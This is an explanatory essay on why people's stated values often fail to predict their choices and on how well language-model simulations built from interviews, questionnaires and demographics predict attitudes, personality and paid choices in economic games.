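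Professional ethicists offer a test of whether reflection closes the gap between stated values and conduct. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors of other subjects on matters such as voting, charity and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against what the professors had done. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, against 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, against 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that was not statistically significant. These percentages don't prove that any individual was a hypocrite, because the ethicists who ate meat may have been the ones who saw nothing wrong with it. But since the ethicists were three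 times as likely to object, the difference in what the two groups ate should have been much bigger. The ethicists' conduct matched their views more closely than the other groups' did on voting, and less closely on charity.

### Why words and choices come apart

Some people know what they do but describe it more favourably, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. Researchers can test for it with a *bogus pipeline*, a machine they attach to participants and falsely claim can detect their true attitudes. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed these experiments in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (1993) and found that people gave less flattering answers when they believed the machine worked. Since the machine detects nothing, the corrections must have come from what participants already knew. Self-presentation can also make people look more consistent than they are.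 Kraus found higher correlations between attitudes and behaviour in studies where people reported their own behaviour, perhaps because people who exaggerate their attitudes exaggerate their conduct to match.

A lie detector can't reveal what people don't know about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they made a trivial choice between identical items, but they may still know what matters most to them, and someone choosing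 a deputy presumably thinks harder than someone choosing stockings. Still, the result makes Argyris's claim that executives are unaware of their own inconsistency easier to believe.

Sometimes a statement is accurate when a person makes it but doesn't predict her later choices because her mind or her circumstances have changed. Conner and Norman describe a study by Conner and Godin in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed relatively stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. Circumstances can also prevent people from acting on intentions they still hold. Intentions about health predict behaviour less well among people living in deprived conditions, possibly because the same goal takes them more time and effort.

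Weakness of will is harder to isolate, because a woman who planned to run but stayed on the sofa looks the same in an attendance record as one whose child fell ill. Conner and Norman report that experiments which change people's attitudes do more to get them to take up a behaviour than to cut one down. This would make sense if resisting temptation is especially hard, but other explanations also fit. The cause matters to anyone looking for endorsed values. The woman who stayed on the sofa may still believe everything she said about exercise and regret not running, while a man who said he loved running only because his date was a runner has given no evidence that he values it.

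### Questions that match the act

People's statements often predict their choices poorly because the question they were asked was too general. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979), in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation*, asked women about birth control and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. Use of the pill had a correlation of only 0.08 with the women's attitude to birth control in general, 0.32 with their attitude to the pill, and 0.53 with their attitude to using it themselves. When the question also named the next two years, the correlation was 0.57. By that standard, a journalist would learn more from asking a manager whether she would promote someone who had opposed her reorganisation in front of the board than from asking whether she welcomes dissent.

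The alternative is to keep the general question and measure a wider range of behaviour. In *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, Russell Weigel and Lee Newman (1976) measured residents' concern for the environment and later gave them several chances to act on it by signing petitions, picking up litter and recycling. Residents' concern predicted most of the single acts rather weakly, but it correlated at 0.62 with an index of all of them. Someone who cares about litter may miss a clean-up because of a bad back, but such accidents tend to cancel out over many occasions.

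A consistent bias does not cancel out. Adding up the manager's dozen promotions only makes the conflict with her interviews more obvious.

Kraus found that attitudes also predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, when the attitudes came to mind easily and stayed stable, and when they rested on direct experience. For example, a director who has enjoyed working under an outspoken deputy can better predict how she would treat the next one than a director who has only read about the benefits.

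### Which values people report most reliably

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) measured how strongly each of the ten broad values in Schwartz's theory of human values correlates with the everyday behaviour that expresses it.

| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation (novelty and excitement); tradition (respect for custom and religion) |
| Moderate | Hedonism (pleasure); power (status and control); universalism (concern for all people and for nature); self-direction (independent thought and action) |
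| Marginal | Security; conformity (not upsetting others or breaking rules); achievement (success by accepted standards); benevolence (care for the people close to one) |

Benevolence, or kindness to the people around one, is in the bottom row. Bardi and Schwartz attribute its marginal correlation with behavior to social pressure. Most groups expect their members to be helpful and polite, so people who care little about kindness often help anyway, and an observer can't easily tell them from people who care a great deal. Office workers face no such pressure to take up skydiving or keep a religious fast, so those who do usually value excitement or tradition. The marginal correlation for benevolence therefore doesn't imply that people lie about it, since their reports may be sincere and still predict little about who will behave differently.

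*The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency* (Wallace, 1993), a review of 240 studies, found that attitudes are better at predicting whether people approach or avoid something than whether they help or harm someone. But *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024), using data from 176,216 people in 78 countries, reports that people with a stronger orientation towards others generally help more and do less harm, and that this pattern is fairly consistent across countries.

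A value also predicts behaviour better when a person cares more about it. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the link between a value and everyday behaviour was stronger among people who rated the value as highly important than among those who rated it low. They relied on self-reported behaviour, which may make the link look stronger than it is. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern over one and two years in a sample of Australian adults. For tradition and universalism, it also held for charitable donations.

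People's feelings about an activity are a better guide to whether they will do it than their opinion of its benefits. According to Conner and Norman, finding a behaviour pleasant or interesting correlates with doing it at 0.30, and thinking it healthy or otherwise beneficial at only 0.19. When researchers include both and control for past behaviour, only feelings remain a significant predictor. The manager who tells journalists that she would rather lose an argument than make a bad decision is describing a benefit of dissent. Whether she can stand being argued with would probably be a better guide to whom she promotes.

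## What can be inferred about choices from a record of statements

A model can learn only a limited amount about the manager's choices from interviews, however many it reads. The limit comes from how people produce statements and choices.

### From dispositions to statements and choices

Let θ stand for the manager's dispositions, meaning everything about her that affects how she talks and acts. Her dispositions and her audience together produce her statements, U. She talks about dissent one way to a journalist and another way to her husband. Her dispositions also produce her choices, A, together with the circumstances of each choice, such as who has applied and how urgently she needs to fill the post. The engineer has U and wants to predict A, which means working back from the statements to the dispositions and then forward to the choice:

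p(A | U) = Σ p(A | θ) × p(θ | U), summed over every possible θ

In words, the engineer lists the kinds of person who might have given these interviews, estimates how likely each kind is, works out what each would choose, and averages the results, giving more weight to the more likely kinds. The formula assumes that speaking doesn't change what the manager does. If she promised on television to promote her next critic, she might do it because she had promised, and her statement would be better evidence than usual.

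*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes writing as a process in which beliefs and desires lead people to form an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. A language model trains only on the words, so it learns a smoothed version of the distribution of what people write. To learn that well, it has to infer something about the writers. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents by three invented types of author, who believed one set of propositions, a different set, or both. No document named its author's type, but a simple classifier could identify it with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through the document. Andreas also describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, although the training data did not include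 star ratings.

So a model can recover hidden facts about an author from text alone, but in both cases the hidden fact changed what people wrote. Training a network to predict the next word does not reward it for distinguishing two kinds of author who write the same things. A manager who wants to hear criticism and a manager who only wants people to think she does may both intend to tell a journalist that they welcome dissent, and the journalist will print the same sentence.

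Information theorists have a general result about this, the *data-processing inequality*. If Â is a prediction computed from U, then

I(A; Â) ≤ I(A; U)

Here I is *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when neither helps predict the other. Summarising the interviews, fine-tuning a model on them and reasoning about them for a week are all ways of processing U. None can add information about whom this manager promotes, though some extract more of the information in the interviews than others.

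The model also brings general knowledge about managers, K, from the rest of its training. The inequality still holds given K: I(A; Â | K) ≤ I(A; U | K). But K affects how much a reader can infer from U. For example, a reader who has learned that executives who constantly talk about loyalty tend to dislike argument can infer more from the interviews than one who hasn't. Any news reports in the training text about the manager's own promotions would be part of the record about her, not general knowledge.

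### An example with ten dollars

Suppose researchers interview a large group of people and then give each of them 10 dollars, which they may share with a stranger. In the interviews, everyone says they would give away half. With real money, 40 per cent give 5 dollars and 60 per cent give 1 dollar.

A model trained on these interviews learns that people say they would give 5. In another town, 90 per cent of people might actually give 5, and if everyone there also said they would give 5, the interviews would look the same. No amount of training on the interviews would let the model distinguish the two towns.

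If the model predicts 5 dollars for everybody, it is correct for 40 per cent of people and off by 4 dollars for the rest, so its mean absolute error is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 dollars. If it was also trained on reports of experiments in which most people gave very little, and therefore predicts 1 dollar for everybody, the error falls by a third, to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 dollars. The model still doesn't distinguish people who share from people who don't.

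Now suppose that some people also tell the interviewer about a time they gave money away when they were short of it themselves. Of those who will go on to share equally, 30 per cent tell such a story, against 10 per cent of the others, so the story is three times likelier to come from a sharer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who tells it will share is

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67

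The probability of sharing rises from 0.40 to 0.67 for people who tell the story and drops slightly, to 0.34, for everyone else. The table compares several ways of predicting the gifts, which actually average $2.60.

| Prediction | Average predicted gift | Mean absolute error | Correlation with actual gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 5.00 | 2.40 | None |
| 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.60 | None |
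| 5 for a random 40 per cent, 1 for the rest | 2.60 | 1.92 | None |
| 5 for those who tell the story, 1 for the rest | 1.72 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 3.67 for those who tell the story, 2.37 for the rest | 2.60 | 1.80 | 0.26 |

The random prediction matches the average gift and the exact share of people who give each amount, but it contains no information about individuals. The predictions in the last row also match the average, and they do contain such information, because each is the average gift of the people it applies to. Yet their mean absolute error is larger than that of predicting 1 for everyone. This measure is lower for guesses near the most common gift, so a researcher who used nothing else would prefer a model that predicts the same gift for everyone.

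General knowledge about people can therefore correct the average, but only clues about individuals can separate one person from another. Correcting the average is useful to a shop deciding how much stock to order, because the shop doesn't need to know which customers will buy. *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2017) proposes a model that allows for systematic biases in what shoppers say they will buy. But an employee who wants to know whether a particular manager will punish an objection needs clues about that manager.

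Knowing whether a person told the story only slightly reduces the uncertainty about whether they will share. That uncertainty starts at 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and falls by about 0.05 bits on average, partly because only 18 per cent of people tell the story.

Statements can be poor predictors even when everybody is honest. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, considers the best case, in which people know the exact odds of their future behaviour and answer yes or no, whichever is more likely. If each person has a 51 per cent chance of taking a job, all of them will correctly say yes, but only about half will take one. A researcher can infer from a yes only that the chance is at least a half.

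Real answers sometimes fall short of that standard but remain informative. Manski looked at a survey of Americans who had left high school in 1972. Of the men who said in 1973 that they expected to be taking vocational courses the next autumn, only 16 per cent did so, compared with 3 per cent of the men who did not expect to. Most of the men who expected to take courses did not, but they were still about five times as likely to do so as the others. Manski suggests asking people for a probability, which would distinguish a man who is 51 per cent sure from one who is 95 per cent sure. Journalists don't ask managers for probabilities, so a model can infer a manager's confidence only from wording, such as the difference between "I'd like to think so" and "of course".

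### Clues in the text

A clue's value depends on how much more likely one kind of person is to produce it than another. If managers who punish dissent are just as likely to say they welcome it as managers who do, the statement is no evidence either way. If a media coach taught every executive to tell interviewers about being talked out of a bad acquisition, the story would no longer distinguish one executive from another, although it would still be true of some of them. In the ten-dollar example, two independent clues, each of which a sharer is three times as likely to produce as a non-sharer, would raise the probability of sharing to 0.86. The same story told to two interviewers counts as only one clue.

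Accounts of past acts are probably the best clues, since people tend to repeat what they have done and others can often check the details. If the manager mentions that she made an engineer her deputy a month after he wrecked her budget proposal, that is better evidence than many remarks about openness. However, she chooses which acts to mention and may have left out many others. General attitudes can be less useful than expected. *PrivacySIM* (2026) had language models simulate people's behavior from their demographics, previous experiences with AI and general attitudes to privacy. The researchers expected the stated attitudes to be the strongest predictor, but they were not always.

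Admissions are useful because people have little reason to invent something unflattering. A manager who says she takes weeks to forgive anyone who contradicts her in front of the board is probably telling the truth. But some admissions are really boasts, such as a job applicant's confession of perfectionism.

A person's circumstances can reveal what she is able to do, regardless of what she wants. If three directors have just left, a manager may have nobody to promote except a critic. To use such facts, a model has to combine them with general knowledge. Park and colleagues found that their interview-based simulations inferred some answers this way and retrieved others directly from the transcript.

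Omissions are harder to use as evidence. If the manager praises dissent in forty interviews and never names a dissenter she promoted, that counts against her, but only if journalists gave her the chance and a manager who had promoted one would have mentioned it. In the ten-dollar example, silence lowered the probability of sharing by only 6 percentage points, because most sharers didn't tell the story either.

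Recorded dialogue, like the awkward moments in an interview, shows a little of the manager's conduct. If another speaker on a conference panel contradicts her, her reply is a small choice about how to treat a critic, though she has much less at stake than when deciding on a promotion.

### Can a fixed persona follow a person from one situation to another?

Even a good description of someone may not be enough to predict how her behaviour changes between situations. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) imagine a city that tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message but leave at once when a neighbour knocks on the door. The model will predict that no wording works if her persona says that she distrusts the authorities, and that every wording works if the persona leaves this out.

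Harry and Feng argue that this is a limit of the design. They call a persona *fixed* if it stays the same in every situation, whether it is a short profile or an interview transcript. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no simulation built on a fixed persona can reproduce the part of a person's behaviour that is specific to both her and the situation.

To isolate that part, they remove everything that the person's own average and the situation's average can explain. Imagine that observers rate how calmly two managers take contradiction, on a scale from 1 to 5:

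| | In private | In front of the board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| A colleague | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The two managers are equally calm on average, and people in general are less calm in front of the board. For each score, Harry and Feng subtract the person's average and the situation's average and add back the overall average. This leaves the manager with 5 − 3 − 4 + 3 = 1 in private and 1 − 3 − 2 + 3 = −1 in front of the board, so she changes more between the two situations than people usually do. Some of this may be typical of her type, if ambitious managers in general get touchy in front of boards. Harry and Feng remove that as well and call what is left Δ.

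Their proof starts from the fact that a simulation's output depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. They then assume that neither the persona nor the situations in which researchers observe the person contain any information about Δ beyond her type and demographics, and that whoever wrote the persona did so without reference to those situations. By the same data-processing argument as before, applied here to one component of behaviour, the simulated remainders have zero covariance with Δ, however capable the model is.

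The assumption about situations is reasonable in an experiment that assigns people to situations at random. It is weaker on a site like Reddit, where people choose which forums to post in. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about the persona. That assumption is plausible for a profile that lists an age, a job and a few traits, but a transcript can easily violate it. If the manager tells an interviewer, "Argue with me all you like in my office, but never in front of a client", the transcript describes how she changes between situations, even though its text is fixed. Harry and Feng accept that the assumption is weaker for interviews, and that it fails for a persona assembled from someone's own responses in different situations. Missing information about how the person varies limits the simulation, and a builder can sometimes supply that information in a fixed text.

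Harry and Feng also calculate a limit for cases where some information does leak in. The covariance can then be at most 4M²√((ε₁ + ε₂)/2), where M is the largest size a remainder can have, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the information about Δ in the persona and in the choice of situation. They conclude that a small leak allows only a small correlation, but the square root makes the limit loose. The covariance can never exceed M² anyway, and the formula already gives M² when the total leak is about 0.18 bits. A leak of 0.05 bits, as much as the story in the ten-dollar example revealed about sharing, would allow a covariance of up to about half the maximum. A few good anecdotes could therefore leak enough information that the formula no longer limits the covariance.

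As an alternative, Harry and Feng propose to store a set of identities for each person, such as parent or employee, and let the situation determine which one the model acts out. This might well produce more lifelike changes. However, the program selects the identity using stored facts about the person that don't change between situations either. The whole store can be treated as a long persona, so the same proof would apply unless the store contained information about Δ.

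Harry and Feng tested both designs with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts from each user in different forums. Software scored the real posts for personality traits. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in those scores, compared with 91 per cent in simulations with a fixed persona and 29 per cent with the alternative design. The fixed personas made the simulated users far too consistent, even if some of the variation in the real scores is noise from judging personality by a single post.

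The test of the proof itself was inconclusive because it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, and the correlation with Δ was 0.026 for the fixed personas and 0.004 for the alternative. Noise in the scores would also have kept a perfect simulation's correlation well below 1.

In another test, Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. The survey had found six effects of people's trust in the healthcare system on their reactions to one of the advertisements. A fixed persona reproduced the direction of five of them, but when Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence naming the advertisement's theme, it reproduced none. Guessing would get three right on average, and their own design got two. A simulation can evidently match real people's responses because of how the prompt happens to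 be worded, so a result from a single version of a prompt deserves little trust.

### Three patterns of error

Experiments on imitation models can go wrong in at least three ways that a single accuracy figure would hide.

One is a *shift towards the stated ideal*, in which the model's predictions differ from what people do and are closer to what they say they do or ought to do. Predicting 5 dollars for everyone is an example. To detect this shift, researchers need statements and real choices from the same people, and must check which the predictions follow when the two conflict.

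Another is a *shift towards the model default*, in which predictions move towards what the model would output with no information about the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured this shift in digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. The same model with an empty persona scored 0.734 and random answers scored 0.629, so nearly all of the twins' improvement over chance came from the model's default behaviour.

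If the model would recommend an equal split to anybody, these two errors can look identical, as they did for the manager who praises dissent. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* points out that the typical personality profile is usually highly desirable, so the average person can also be confused with the ideal. People with unusual ideals, like the manager who praises unity, help tell the errors apart. If someone openly says that he would keep all 10 dollars and the model still predicts an equal split, it isn't following his statements.

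The remaining pattern is a *correct average with no individual information*, like the random prediction in the ten-dollar example. Psychologists who study first impressions have long had to guard against it. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* gives the example of Paige, who seems to judge Tyler's personality accurately. She may have noticed something about Tyler, or she may only know what people are usually like, which often suffices because most people are fairly typical. Psychologists call accuracy that comes from knowing what people are usually like *normative accuracy*, and accuracy about how a person differs from the average *distinctive accuracy*.

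Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They had GPT-4 and three small open models, all much weaker than current systems, fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users. For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but about 1.1 for the least open quarter, as one would expect if it rated nearly everyone as open. Gemma, one of the small models, did slightly better without the users' posts than with them.

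A correlation can reveal the problem, but only if researchers calculate it across people for each question. If they calculate it across questions for one person, it can be high merely because the model has learned which questions most people answer with a high score. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people and got an average of 0.20 for the full twins. Twins built from 14 demographic facts alone reached 0.145, so much of the full twins' correlation could reflect differences between demographic groups. A stricter test would compare people of the same age, income and politics who made different choices, and check whether the model can predict each person's choice.

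## Simulations built from interviews and questionnaires, tested on answers and on paid choices

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 people who gave interviews and then made decisions about real money, as in the ten-dollar example. In the latest version of their study, from 2026, simulations built from interviews and questionnaires predict people's attitudes and self-rated personalities fairly well. In games played for money, the same simulations predict people's choices no better than simulations built only from age, gender, race and politics.

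### Five descriptions of each person

The participants were American adults who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours in the summer of 2024. The script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier programme of interviews about life in the United States, so nobody had written the questions to suit the predictions. The interviewer first asked for the person's life story, then covered family, policing, politics, health and money, adding about 80 follow-up questions of its own. Its last question, "What do you value the most in your life?", was a direct request for espoused values.

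Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also rated themselves on 44 statements that measure the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), played five games for money and took part in five short psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The second round shows how closely people reproduce their own answers, and no simulation can reasonably be expected to do much better.

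Park and colleagues built five simulations of each person by giving the model a line of demographic facts, a paragraph the person had written about themselves, their questionnaire answers, their interview transcript, or the transcript and questionnaire answers together. They always removed the answer that the model had to predict, and for personality they removed every answer about the same trait. They also dropped 27 survey questions that had appeared in the interview in nearly the same words, which left 150. The prompt ends with an instruction to "predict how this person answered". This puts the model in the position of an outside reader, who can allow for a gap between what the person says and what they do.

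The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o, which first wrote notes on each participant in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For the 2026 version, the researchers repeated every simulation with Claude Opus 5.5 and a much shorter prompt. They also corrected several mistakes. One script had replaced a simulation's unreadable answers with the participant's own, which helped inflate the correlations for attitudes. The data also listed two people's contributions in one game as 400 on a scale from 0 to 4. Without those two entries, people are more consistent in the games than the earlier version suggested, so the simulations fall further short of that consistency.

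The 2024 and 2026 versions also report accuracy differently. The main figure in 2024 was relative accuracy, which is a simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. For simulations built from interviews it was 85 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every participant the most common answer to each of the 150 questions would score about 75 per cent on the same scale. The 2026 version reports the raw figures alongside the participants' consistency.

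### Attitudes and personality

The table shows the main results. For attitudes, the table gives the percentage of answers that match the participant's own. Personality errors are measured in points on a scale from 1 to 5, and errors in the games are fractions of the range of possible choices.

| What the model received | Attitudes: matching answers | Big Five: correlation | Big Five: average error | Paid games: average error |
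|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model: the typical answer for everyone | 59.3% | None | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Questionnaire answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and questionnaire answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| No model: the participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

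Predictions based on demographic facts, or on paragraphs that people wrote about themselves, are barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. One participant's paragraph describes a 20-year-old New Yorker who likes sports, travel and the outdoors and values family a lot. That may be how the writer wants a stranger to see them, but it does little to help predict their answer to a question about gun permits.

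Simulations built from interviews or from questionnaires are each about nine percentage points more accurate than simulations built from demographics. Using both sources raises the gain to twelve points, which closes nearly two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic simulations and how consistently people repeat their own answers. One man in the study shows why an interview helps. He called himself a Republican and backed the party on immigration, but he also supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A model that knew only his party would probably get the last two wrong.

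Much of the gain from the interviews comes from things that participants more or less said in them. Park and colleagues used a model to check 200 of the transcripts for survey answers. By its count, a transcript stated about one answer in ten and stated or implied about four in ten. A participant who says she no longer trusts banks, for example, has nearly answered the survey's question about confidence in banks. The transcripts covered 70 per cent of answers about facts and habits but only 26 per cent of those about political attitudes. Yet the interviews also improved predictions by about five points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, so the simulations were also using weaker clues.

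Two further tests suggest that the material useful for predicting attitudes is spread throughout an interview, with much repetition, and doesn't depend on the speaker's hesitations or phrasing. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, it fell to 68.7 per cent.

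The Big Five correlations in the table are inflated because the researchers calculated them across the five traits for each person, so a model can score well by knowing what people are usually like. Simulations given only demographics reach 0.73 on this measure, although their average error is no smaller than that of predicting the sample mean for everybody. The interview simulation still captures a good deal about individuals. Its correlation is 0.56 when calculated across people, separately for each trait, compared with 0.86 for the participants' own retest.

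Simulated people were also too coherent. In the real sample, the correlation between political ideology and attitudes, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.26. People called themselves liberal or conservative but disagreed with their own side on quite a lot. The average was 0.38 in simulations built from interviews and questionnaires, and 0.57 in those built from demographics alone. Simulated personality ratings agreed with one another more closely than real ones do, though this is partly because real people fill in forms carelessly. A model would make errors like these if it treated someone's self-description as a set of principles and applied them everywhere.

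### Five games with real money

In the *dictator game*, a participant receives 5 dollars and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. In the *trust game*, the first player receives 3 dollars and can send any part of it to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Everybody plays both roles. In the *public goods game*, four people receive 4 dollars each and choose how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally, so each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players earn 6 dollars each if both cooperate and 4 dollars each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 8 dollars and the other player earns 2. The participants knew that one of the five games would decide a real bonus of up to 10 dollars.

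No simulation predicted these choices reliably better than the sample mean. The average error was 0.27 from demographics and 0.28 or 0.29 after adding an interview or questionnaire answers, and the differences between the five simulations were not statistically significant. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so they had no commercial reason to look for this result.

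As the ten-dollar example showed, an average error can hide information about individuals. The better test is whether, within each game, the people predicted to give more actually did. Park and colleagues also report these correlations between predicted and actual giving.

| Game | Demographics | Interview | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: amount given | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
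| Trust game: amount sent | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Trust game: share returned | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Public goods game: amount contributed | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

So the interviews do contain some information about who will be generous, but it isn't much. By the rough conversion used earlier for attitudes and behaviour, someone betting on which of two participants would give more would win about 54 per cent of the time with the interview simulation and 51 per cent with demographics. Someone who knew what both had done in the same game two weeks before or after would win about 65 per cent. (The conversion assumes bell curves, and choices in games are lumpier than that.)

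People's own inconsistency explains some of the shortfall. In a group of 200 participants, only 53 per cent of choices in the games were the same two weeks later, compared with 80 per cent of survey answers. But when the researchers estimated what each correlation would be if people and simulations answered with perfect consistency, the correlation for the games was still far lower than for the survey.

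| Interview simulation, compared across people | Correlation | Corrected for inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, on questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Big Five traits | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Choices within each game | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Switching from GPT-4o to a better model, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the interview simulation's accuracy on attitudes by almost four points, but its average correlation within the games rose only from 0.09 to 0.11.

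### Why the interviews helped so little with the games

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is involved. They cite research in which a chance to gain a good reputation made fairly selfish people more generous, but had less effect on people who were already generous. An interview could describe both kinds of person accurately without showing how each would treat an anonymous stranger when 5 dollars is at stake.

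This explanation is close to the distinction between espoused and operative values, and it may well be right. However, the study doesn't test it against the simpler explanation that the interviews didn't cover the behaviour the games measure. The interviewer asked about savings, debts and whether the person could find 400 dollars in an emergency, but not about sharing money with strangers. In the 200 transcripts that the model checked, nobody said how they would play any of the games. The model found some basis for inferring a choice in 5.5 per cent of cases, and in only 1 per cent for the prisoner's dilemma. Davidson and Jaccard's study of birth control showed that general questions predict particular acts poorly, and a two-hour interview about someone's life is very general compared with a choice in a dictator game.

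Missing topics can't be the whole explanation, though. Weak clues helped predict attitudes that the interview never touched, but they hardly helped predict behavior in the games. The questionnaires included standard questions about whether most people can be trusted, are fair and try to be helpful, which seem relevant to sending money to a stranger. Yet the predictions of the simulation that had these answers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the amounts people sent.

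An experiment could ask interviewees how they would divide the 5 dollars and then give them the 5 dollars to divide. If a simulation reproduced their answers but still predicted their choices badly, the problem would be that the values they expressed differ from the ones they act on. If its predictions improved a lot, the problem would be that the original interview covered the wrong subjects. Park and colleagues propose something similar for future work, a questionnaire in which people make hypothetical divisions of money between themselves and others.

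### Were the simulated players too generous or too selfish?

Park and colleagues find *hyper-rationality*, the tendency of simulated people to choose more like calculating earnings-maximisers than real people do. Richer descriptions of the person did not reduce it. If the model had copied people's ideals, its simulated players should have been too generous instead.

To measure it, the researchers worked out which choice would have earned a participant the most in each game, given how the others actually played. This is the selfish choice except when deciding how much to send in the trust game. Second players in that game returned 47 per cent of the tripled money on average, and anything above a third gives the sender a profit, so sending everything was the most profitable choice. The researchers then measured how far the simulated average lay beyond the human average in the profitable direction,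 counting zero if it lay on the other side, and averaged the results over the five games. The result was 0.043 with interviews and questionnaires, 0.042 with demographics, and 0.013 for the participants' own second round.

The individual games tell a less tidy story. Park and colleagues give average choices for three of them.

| Game | Most profitable choice | People | Demographics | Interview and questionnaire answers |
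|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share sent | Send everything | 68% | 54% | 52% |
| Public goods game: share contributed | Contribute nothing | 74% | 56% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperate | Defect | 64% | 98% | 70% |

Simulated players erred towards profit only in the public goods game. In the trust game they sent less than real people did, although sending more would have earned them more, and in the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated more often. The public goods game accounts for most of the headline figure of 0.043, because its excess of 18 percentage points, averaged over five games, contributes 0.036. The remainder is so small that simulated players in the dictator game can have kept at most about 25 cents more than real people did, and they may have kept less than real people.

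The simulated players contributed about half, sent about half and usually cooperated, so "hyper-rational" describes them poorly. With no information about anybody, the same model contributed half, sent half and always cooperated, so these errors look more like a pull towards its default than like greed. The richer descriptions moved it away from the default only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they made the simulated players less cooperative and more like the real ones. If the model had been borrowing noble sentiments from the interviews, the simulated players should have become more cooperative.

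Fine-tuning produced a different error. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews, questionnaires and game choices of some participants and tested it on others. Its average error in the games fell to 0.24, the lowest of any model in the study, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It sent 90 per cent of the money in the trust game and contributed 90 per cent to the public good, well above what people did. This is likely because many people gave everything and, as in the ten-dollar example, predicting a common choice for everybody keeps the average error low.

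The fine-tuned model's hyper-rationality score is 0.044, almost the same as before, even though the model gives so much away. The whole score comes from the trust game, where the model sent 22 percentage points more than people did. Sending more is profitable in that game, so it adds to the score, and 0.22 divided by five is 0.044. The score can therefore result from contributing too little or from trusting too much, and judging whether a simulation is selfish requires looking at the separate games first.

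The human averages may also partly reflect confusion. Participants answered twelve questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs, and on average gave the usual answer to only 8.5. Some who contributed generously to the public good may not have realised that it cost them money. To the extent that they were confused, a simulation's lower contribution isn't an error about their values.

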